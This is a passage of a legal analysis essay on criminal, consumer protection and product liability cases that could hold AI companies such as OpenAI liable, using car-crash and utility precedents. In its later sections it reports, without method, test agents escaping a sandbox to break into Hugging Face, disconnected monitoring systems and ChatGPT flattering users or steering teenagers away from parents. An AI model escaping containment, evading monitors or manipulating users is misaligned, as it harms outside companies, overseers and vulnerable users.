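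The case is more useful to prosecutors on causation. The van driver's carelessness did not automatically break the chain of causation between Ford's conduct and the deaths, although Leibman notes that it might have under the rule federal courts applied to Indiana cases until 1977. Carmakers can foresee that careless drivers will hit their cars. A gunman's decision to kill is a bigger obstacle in a case against a chatbot company.

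### Charging the person at the wheel

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. Her phone was streaming a TV show at the time, according to Voice Media Group. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's automated braking had been switched off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which left Vasquez to intervene.

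According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so Yavapai County took over the case. Its county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, but recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which focused the rest of the investigation on Vasquez.

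Polk may have reasoned that Uber had a safeguard, an employee whose job was to watch the road, and that it failed because she was not watching. On that view, no manager had consciously disregarded the danger. The argument for charging Uber is that people lose concentration when a machine does nearly all the driving, and the company had made one person's attention the last safeguard. Eight months after Polk's letter, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, published its final report, which named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers.

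A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Under the federal attribution rule, her crime could have counted as Uber's, but many states have narrower rules. Polk had also closed the case against Uber before Vasquez's indictment.

Los Angeles prosecutors charged a Tesla driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, over a crash on 29 December 2019. He was using Autopilot, which can steer and keep a distance from other cars, but which Tesla says the driver must supervise. The car left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), Aziz Riad appears to have been the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system.

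A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years but received probation. Fortune (2023) reported in December that he would pay $23,000 in restitution. That same week, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system for checking that Autopilot drivers were paying attention.

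Tesla itself faced no criminal charge. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith said in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) that Tesla's engineers arguably should have known drivers would trust the system too much. Ford and General Motors used cameras to check that drivers were watching and mostly confined their systems to freeways, so a prosecutor could have shown that other safeguards were available. But to prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have needed evidence of what particular people at Tesla knew before December 2019.

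Drivers are easier to convict because the law already requires them to watch the road, and because a court can judge the few seconds before a crash more easily than years of engineering decisions. Convicting them may well be fair, but neither Vasquez nor Aziz Riad had any control over the system's design, and their convictions did not change it.

A civil jury can divide blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered another 2019 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that jurors will blame a company for a crash even when a distracted driver was plainly at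 fault, but it does not show that they would convict one, because a criminal jury cannot find a company one-third guilty and would also need proof of its mental state.

### Charging the false report instead of the crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived.

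It would have been hard to charge anyone at Cruise over those events, because no one had died, another driver had caused the first collision, and software had made the decision to pull over. The conduct of Cruise's employees the next day was much easier to prosecute, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, they described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part did not play. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash.

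Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The company admitted the charge in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on pursuing the case as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete report, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and California had revoked its permit.

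The charge against Cruise avoids nearly every problem that autonomous output creates. Employees wrote the report as part of their jobs, and the prosecutor only had to prove what they knew about a crash that had already happened. Intent could still have been disputed at trial, because Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the same day as the false report. A defence lawyer would have asked why a company that wanted to hide the dragging handed over a recording of it. But Cruise never corrected the written report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the crash.

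General Motors itself had reached a similar agreement in 2015. It admitted that it had failed to tell customers and NHTSA about a deadly safety defect, and it forfeited $900 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. A concealment case can be costly for a company, but it punishes dishonesty about a product and leaves open whether selling the product was a crime. This kind of charge would not apply to a company that releases an equally dangerous product and reports every accident truthfully.

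### Ignored warnings at PG&E

The Camp Fire of November 2018 killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California, and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. It started when a worn, nearly century-old metal hook failed on a transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in the country.

In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The district attorney of Butte County, Michael Ramsey, left out the remaining death because he could not prove that the utility had caused it. KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020) describes the grand jury's findings, which include several warnings about the same power line:

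- In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line, writing that "the probability of that failure is imminent".
- PG&E set aside $200,000 for the project but cancelled it in 2009, over the project manager's objections.
- In December 2012 a tower on the line collapsed and pulled down four others. An engineer recommended inspecting the remaining towers, but PG&E did not do so.

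PG&E was still on probation when the Camp fire broke out, because a federal jury had convicted it in 2016 over a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. Another jury had found it guilty in 1997 over an earlier wildfire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over Camp fire* (2020).

Ford had received warnings too, but it had started a recall before the crash in Indiana, whereas PG&E had cancelled the repair. A warning helps a prosecutor most when the company understood it, could afford to act on it and decided not to. Causation was also much simpler in Ramsey's case, because he had to connect a broken hook to a fire without another person's actions, such as a van driver's or a gunman's, in between.

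The pleas are less useful as a legal precedent, because no jury or appeals court tested Ramsey's theory. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they did not have enough evidence. At a trial, PG&E could have asked how a company can be guilty of manslaughter if prosecutors cannot prove that any one of its employees was, but it had strong reasons to avoid one. It was in bankruptcy and hoped to have its recovery plan approved by the end of that month, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. Ramsey also agreed to bring no further charges in return for the pleas. The fine was $3.5 million, the legal maximum, or roughly $40,000 per death. PG&E's settlements over this and other wildfires came to $25.5 billion.

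### How language models differ

In a shooting case, the person closest to the harm is the gunman, and prosecutors will charge him whatever they decide about the chatbot. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that person is probably the engineer who started the test. Traffic law requires drivers to watch the road, but no comparable rule sets how closely an engineer must watch hundreds of agents working at once. A prosecutor who charged the engineer would risk repeating the Tempe case, in which the only defendant was an employee who had not designed the system she was supposed to supervise.

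Faults in a language model are also harder to identify. PG&E's engineer could name a section of line and say what it would cost to replace. A language model has no equivalent of the worn hook, because its harmful answers come from the same network of numbers as its useful ones, and retraining it to prevent them may make it worse at something else. A safety researcher's warning that a model sometimes tries to escape its test environment is therefore less specific than the 2007 request, and an executive could more plausibly say that nobody knew how to fix the problem. This excuse would be weaker if the warning concerned an ordinary security measure, such as a test server's connection to the internet.

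In other respects AI companies are easier to prosecute than Ford was. Ford had to find 1.5 million cars and persuade their owners to bring them in, so jurors could believe it was doing its best. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls and can quickly change the model or add a filter for all its users. A company that knew about a dangerous fault and left it in place for 41 days would need a better explanation than Ford's. A company that has published its model for anyone to download is in a worse position than Ford, because it cannot recall the copies.

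Indiana could not use a new criminal law to prosecute Ford for designing the Pinto before that law existed, but it could prosecute the company for what it failed to do afterwards. An AI company provides its service anew every day, so a new criminal law could cover a model released before the law passed if the company kept running it.

Cruise had to report its crash because federal rules require reports on accidents involving automated vehicles. AI companies have few comparable duties, and a company that says nothing about an incident has not filed a false record. But knowingly falsifying a document to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime even if the conduct under investigation was legal, and many states have similar laws. California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages does not describe this offence, since an unhelpful answer is not necessarily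 false. If an employee deleted an agent's logs or backdated a safety review to mislead investigators, prosecutors could point to a person's act and intent, which they have not been able to do so far in the cases about chatbots and AI agents.

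## Consumer protection cases against AI companies

Prosecutors could charge Cruise because its employees had sent a regulator a false report, even though the crash itself was not clearly a crime. Consumer protection law similarly lets civil enforcers sue a company over what it told the public about its product, even when no statute clearly covers the harm. They do not have to prove that anyone at the company intended harm or even noticed a risk. Every state attorney general can bring such a case, so most enforcers who want to act against an AI company start with consumer protection law.

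### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and most state laws follow it at least in part. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who took it that way would be acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
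3. The claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, and it does not have to find a customer who believed them. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertises an error rate it has never measured breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right. Vague boasts that nobody takes literally, which lawyers call puffery, are lawful.

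Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. It also has three conditions:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. The practice has no benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

An unfair practice need not involve a false statement. In 1984 the FTC applied an earlier version of the test to International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel at anyone who loosened the fuel cap. Across more than a million tractors, the fault had killed at least one person and burned eleven others. The FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive but its failure to warn farmers properly was unfair. A very rare failure can count as a substantial injury if the harm is severe and a warning would have cost little. That reasoning could help in a case about a chatbot that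 gives dangerous advice in a tiny share of conversations.

Neither federal test requires intent, but state laws vary. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act bans unfair as well as deceptive practices and applies even if a practice misled nobody. But it covers concealing a fact only if the company intended others to rely on the concealment. The provision that the Texas attorney general enforces covers "false, misleading, or deceptive" practices and has no general ban on unfair ones, so the attorney general needs a misleading statement or something close to one.

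### How a safety promise becomes a false statement

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an early settlement of this kind with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold AI software for summarising patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. No Texas statute limited how often such software could invent facts, but Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

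Paxton could challenge the rate of severe errors that Pieces advertised, below one in 100,000 summaries, without showing that a faulty summary had injured a patient. Such a rate is hard to support because reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident in it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures in its advertising and to tell customers about harmful uses of the product that it knew of or should have known of.

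Enforcers can also use consumer protection law when a chatbot advises an attacker. It would be very hard to convict OpenAI as an accomplice to a user's crime, and no statute clearly requires a chatbot to refuse questions about when a building is busiest. But if a company tells parents that its chatbot recognises signs of violence and will not help, while its own tests show that it often helps, the promise is misleading from the day the company publishes it. An enforcer can sue over that promise without proving that the chatbot's answer caused a shooting, which is the hardest part of a manslaughter case.

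These cases depend a good deal on how specific the company's promise was. Florida's civil complaint against OpenAI opens with the company's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so", according to News From The States. A product built with safety in mind can still be unsafe, so OpenAI can argue that the phrase is puffery or even true. A statement that the chatbot refers every violent threat to a human reviewer would be much easier to disprove. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, although a company that says nothing about a known danger may still be acting unfairly.

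The people a company deceives can also differ from the people who get hurt. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that shooters had help "because of" OpenAI's misrepresentations about ChatGPT. That link is weak, because an attacker does not choose a chatbot for its safety record. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT and order it to pay penalties without deciding whether the company had any responsibility for the deaths.

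### Rytr and tools that other people can misuse

The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, tested whether a company can break the law just by supplying a tool that others could use to deceive. One of Rytr's features could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, with specifics the user had never supplied. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews.

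The FTC alleged that Rytr's review-writing feature gave customers the means to deceive shoppers, and that the feature was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and a final order in December 2024 barred it from selling a service for writing reviews. The commissioners had split three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

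Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of the law.

The reversal is easier to defend on the evidence in this case than as a general rule. The complaint relied on what subscribers could do with the drafts, not on proof that particular fake reviews had misled shoppers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), by contrast, a company's website let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it for years, and the company knew. The Ninth Circuit held that the company's own conduct was unfair, even though other people had committed the fraud and many victims had never dealt with the company. *Neovi* is still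 good law, so a supplier can be liable if misuse is actually happening, causes real losses and would be cheap to prevent.

A case against a company whose chatbot helped an attacker would fall between *Neovi* and Rytr. The injury is real, as in *Neovi*, but a general-purpose chatbot has many more legitimate uses than Rytr's review feature. An enforcer would do better to challenge a missing safeguard than the chatbot as a whole, because the company would then have to explain how anyone benefited from its answering the questions the safeguard would have blocked.

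The reversal does not bind the states. But the consumer laws of Alabama, Arizona, Florida and Texas direct or allow courts to consider the FTC's interpretations, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite the reversal.

### The FTC's chatbot orders and the 2026 subpoenas

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies made money from engagement, tested for harm to children before and after release, and enforced age limits, and what they told users and parents about the risks.

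The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers can still lead to a case. For example, if a company told the FTC that it had found a serious risk to teenagers, investigators could check what it was telling parents when it found the risk.

In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation that could lead to charges. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These were probably civil investigative demands, although press reports call them subpoenas.

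Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. Testimony can add to what company documents show, because investigators can ask an executive under oath what a vague sentence in a safety report meant and who had read it before the company advertised the product.

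No complaint from the investigation had become public by early December 2026. On Rytr, the FTC objected to punishing a company for misuse that might happen. That reasoning would not prevent a complaint here, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins that did happen. The FTC would still have to show an injury to consumers for an unfairness case, or a misleading claim for a deception case.

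### The multistate subpoena and the suits of 14 October

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. In June 2026, as OpenAI was preparing to go public, several states subpoenaed it as part of a 42-state investigation into user safety. The company said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and promised to respond "constructively," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

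On 14 October, Iowa, Nebraska, Kansas, Arkansas, West Virginia, Montana, Idaho and Arizona sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, notes that all of their attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Six of the states had also signed the August letter about the Hugging Face intrusion. The eight states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

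Each of the eight states sued in its own courts under its own consumer protection law. Each can therefore rely on the particular wording of its statute, and one unfavourable ruling will not end all eight cases. However, the eight judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and advertising.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Their deception claim is that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of creating rogue agents that broke into other companies' systems.

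Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI over both deceptive practices and risks to minors (Filips, 2026, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). The title of her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, emphasizes deception, but one of her main allegations concerns design. She alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

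That allegation fits the unfairness test well. A teenager confiding in a chatbot is likely to have trouble noticing that it is steering them away from other help, and their parents cannot see the conversation, so neither can easily avoid the harm. It is also hard to think of a benefit that would outweigh the harm. Mayes would still have to prove that the chatbot behaves this way often enough, or with serious enough results, to cause substantial injury.

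OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not want) and had found nothing close to the July intrusion.

OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls, in August. The Associated Press notes that the conduct alleged in the lawsuits may all predate the launch. OpenAI could still face penalties for earlier violations, but a judge may see less need for an injunction if the problem has been fixed. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of its protections do not work as intended. If OpenAI advertises a parental control that fails, enforcers can sue over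 that claim too.

### The Texas suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October in Collin County, near Dallas. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, a law on children's use of online services.

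The first count shows how an enforcer can pursue harms by alleging false statements about the product. Paxton alleges that ChatGPT is unreliable while "falsely representing that reliability", and that it promotes self-harm while "falsely representing its safety". A company that calls an unreliable product reliable may be breaking the DTPA, even though giving unreliable answers is not an offence in itself.

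Much of the wording comes from the complaint Florida filed four months earlier. Both states attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users" and blame the company for harms ranging from mass shootings to lost critical thinking skills. Many of these harms would be hard to connect to a particular advertisement, but they make a powerful story for a jury.

Paxton also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust. The false statement would be autonomous output, since nobody at OpenAI writes the sentence when the chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it cares. That would be a serious obstacle in criminal law, but a deception claim requires no guilty mind, and a business is ordinarily responsible for what its sales tools tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed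 about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. OpenAI could reply that users know they are talking to software and that no reasonable adult would take the words literally, but that defence is less convincing when the user is 13.

Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas law allows personal liability in some circumstances. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court held that a homebuilder's salesman was liable under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) for his own misleading statements to buyers, even though he was speaking for his employer. Paxton will therefore need to identify what Altman himself said or did.

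Paxton's petition opens with a 2015 remark it attributes to Altman, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The remark is poor evidence of deception, because publicly warning about AI does not suggest to people that the product is safe. Paxton's better argument is that parents cannot learn from a warning about the distant future whether a chatbot will discuss suicide with their child today.

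Paxton wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an injunction that would go far beyond correcting advertisements. It would require OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. OpenAI said governments have an important role in setting AI safety standards, but repeated that the rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

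OpenAI may also object to being sued in Texas. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes two earlier cases that could help OpenAI. Google persuaded an appeals court in 2025 that statements its employees had made outside Texas did not give the state's courts jurisdiction over it. TikTok had a case moved out of Galveston County by arguing that having users there did not amount to doing business there. Neither argument addresses whether the advertising was honest, and both companies' cases continued or settled, but such disputes can delay a suit for months.

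### Alabama and the unreleased model

All of these suits concern ChatGPT, which people in the state use, whereas Alabama's investigation applies consumer law to a model that nobody could buy. After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They listed warning signs from press reports, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and asked the company to preserve its records and stop this kind of testing. They did not identify any misleading statement to consumers.

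Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena three weeks later. According to his announcement, the investigation will determine whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws. The announcement does not mention a false claim either. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would send a technical report to the authorities and publish its findings. OpenAI published a report in late August.

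Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, told CBS News that by mid-September OpenAI had not handed over everything Alabama wanted. Before deciding on further action, she wanted to know what had happened, why, and how OpenAI planned to fix it (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). No lawsuit by Alabama had become public by early December.

If Marshall sues, he will have to explain who the deceived consumer is, and none of the three plausible candidates fits well.

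| Possible consumer | Did OpenAI mislead them? | Did the intrusion injure them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No sign that it relied on anything OpenAI told it | Yes, it had to rebuild machines and hire specialists |
| Alabamians who use ChatGPT | Possibly, if OpenAI misdescribed its safety testing | Not as far as is known |
| Alabamians with data on the systems the agents entered | No sign of it | The agents may have put their data at risk, but no loss is known |

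Hugging Face suffered the clearest injury, but it is a company, and Alabama's act defines a consumer as a natural person who buys goods or services for personal, family or household use. It also was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in. Marshall can sue in the public interest without representing a victim, but he still has to show a practice that the act prohibits.

The case for ChatGPT's users is the most promising under a deception theory. If OpenAI had told the public that it tested dangerous models in secure isolation while its staff knew the isolation was unreliable, the statement could have been misleading even though the model was unreleased. The eight states similarly argue that OpenAI gave a false impression of its safety testing. The weak point is materiality, because a person choosing a chatbot for homework or recipes may not care how its maker tests a different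 model unless the testing could affect them.

Yaffee (2026), in *Alabama AG warns Americans' 'worst fears' about AI are true*, reports that Marshall was concerned about Alabamians' exposure to data breaches. This is a claim of unfairness. Under the federal test, Marshall would mainly have to show that substantial injury to consumers was likely, because the public cannot avoid a break-in by an agent they have never heard of, and any benefit from testing a model's hacking skills does not depend on leaving the model a way out of the test. Alabama's act, however, bans "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices and does not mention unfair ones. Marshall could argue that careless testing is unconscionable, but courts usually apply that word to bargains in which one side takes gross advantage of the other.

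Texas has tried to avoid the problem by arguing that its DTPA claims do not require a consumer. Bracewell and Syed, whose law firm has represented Google against the state, write that Paxton treats the DTPA as a tool against deception in general, whether or not anyone relied on a statement or suffered harm. In December 2025 he added a DTPA claim that did not mention consumers to an antitrust suit against Epic Systems, which makes hospital software. His claims against Meta and Google over face and voice data covered people who did not use the companies' products.

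TikTok has challenged part of this approach, arguing that its users are not "consumers" because the DTPA defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease", and TikTok is free. An appeals court refused to intervene in January 2026, but the Texas Supreme Court has not decided the point. ChatGPT also has a free version, so OpenAI could make the same argument. Even if Texas wins and enforcers do not need to show a consumer, they would still need to show a deceptive statement, which the public case over the Hugging Face intrusion has so far lacked.

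### Making policy without legislation

The breadth of these laws makes them useful to enforcers but also attracts criticism. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), describes Paxton's campaign as "regulation through enforcement". Critics object that an attorney general can use a vague ban on deception to impose rules that no legislature has debated, and that a company learns the rules only when it is sued.

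The choice of target can also look political. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued, and Elon Musk, who owns the rival chatbot Grok, was financing much of his campaign. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, although the chatbot had produced sexual deepfakes, including of children. This supports OpenAI's complaint that rules should apply to everyone, but it does not make the allegations against the company false.

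Enforcers answer that they are applying laws that legislatures deliberately wrote broadly to cover new schemes. The privacy group EPIC supported Florida's suit with the slogan "No law has an AI exemption" in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Robertson made the more practical argument that an attorney general's tools are "a lot more agile" than lawmaking in Congress, according to Knowles.

Enforcers have a strong case when they challenge a specific claim. Existing law already bars a company from advertising an error rate it cannot support, and the Pieces settlement required little more than honesty about the numbers. The critics' argument is stronger against Paxton's proposed injunction, which would require a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new model. That would amount to a licensing system for one company, run by a county court in Texas. A legislature would normally decide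 who should approve models and by what standard.

Judges could draw that line, but they may not get the chance. Bracewell and Syed observe that DTPA cases against technology companies tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalties. A company that expects a huge penalty may agree to new safeguards instead, and the attorney general can then present those safeguards to the company's competitors as the standard, even though no court has decided that the law requires them.

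## Product liability and public nuisance suits by states

Alabama can point to an injured company, Hugging Face, but not to an obvious false statement to a consumer. Tort law, the law of accidents, does not require a false statement. Courts developed it for people hurt by careless drivers and faulty machines, and they can use it to order a business to pay because its product was too dangerous or the business took too little care.

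State attorneys general have mostly left product liability and public nuisance claims to injured people. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that in February 2025 the attorneys general's national association named consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the main tools for AI cases. The suits eight states filed in October 2026 follow that pattern. Florida had gone further in June by adding negligence, product liability and public nuisance claims, and California brought its own nuisance claim in November.

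### What a state must prove

| Claim | What the state has to show | Useful evidence about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and caused foreseeable harm | How long the company tested the model and which known problems it left in place |
| Strict liability for a design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous when the product reached users, and it caused an injury | How the system behaves in dangerous situations, and whether a safer version was possible |
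| Strict liability for failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Advertisements, on-screen notices and internal risk reports |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares | How many people are at risk, and what the company could do to stop it |

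Liability for a design defect is "strict" because a company has to pay for a defective design even if it took every reasonable care. Courts use two main tests for a defect: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, plaintiffs usually have to describe a safer design that the company could have used. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require this in a 2015 asbestos case, which helps the state because a safer language model is hard to specify.

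Product liability and public nuisance claims don't require anyone at the company to have wanted the harm. What people there knew can still matter, but it is generally enough that they should have known of the risk.

Negligence and product liability claims are harder for a state to bring because they normally belong to whoever was hurt, and a chatbot cannot injure a state government in the way it might injure a teenager. Florida asserts that its attorney general can bring such claims whenever the public interest requires. OpenAI can reply that the victims' families are already suing for the same injuries. Public nuisance avoids this dispute because the claim has always belonged mainly to governments.

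### Florida's ten counts

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when Attorney General James Uthmeier's office filed its *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County on 1 June. Kentucky had sued Character.AI earlier that year. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the Kentucky suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

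The first four counts rely on Florida's consumer protection law and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deception, and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. The fifth and sixth are for negligence and gross negligence, the seventh for defective design, and the eighth for failure to warn. The ninth alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, and the tenth a public nuisance.

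Two of the counts, gross negligence and fraud, depend more on what people at OpenAI were thinking. For gross negligence, Florida alleges a "conscious disregard" for the safety of others, which is close to criminal recklessness. Fraud in Florida requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, but the complaint alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. If Florida can prove only that OpenAI should have known, it should lose the fraud count but could still win on defective design.

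#### The alleged defects

Florida describes ChatGPT as defective in several ways:

- It agrees with users too readily. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no".
- It talks like a person, using "I" and imitating emotion, which encourages users to confide in it.
- Its memory feature, which was on by default, uses personal details from earlier conversations to draw people further in.
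- The free version does not check users' ages, and parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in limited situations.

The complaint is weaker on what OpenAI should have built instead. Florida proposes a chatbot without the harmful features and argues that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists, tested more and kept its safety teams. Those are management practices, and a jury deciding whether a design was defective needs another design to compare it with. Florida could make that comparison with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, conceding that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida's rules of evidence generally bar using a later fix to prove a defect, but they allow evidence of the fix if the company claims that one was not feasible.

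The design claim fits some of the alleged harms better than others. Few parents would expect a homework tool to help a 16-year-old write a suicide note, as the complaint says ChatGPT did for Adam Raine in California. An attacker who asks when a building is busiest and gets an answer gets what he expected. His victims did not use the product, but Florida has let bystanders bring strict liability claims since a 1976 case in which a reversing road grader hit a woman. For bystanders, a test that weighs the product's dangers against its benefits makes more sense than one based on users' expectations.

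Failure-to-warn claims have a similar limit. A notice that ChatGPT may encourage self-harm could lead a parent to keep a child off it, but no notice would have deterred the Florida State gunman. Florida also relies on OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but OpenAI can also argue that it was a published warning. Florida can answer that parents do not read technical reports and that the advertisements they saw did not mention the risk.

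#### What Florida wants

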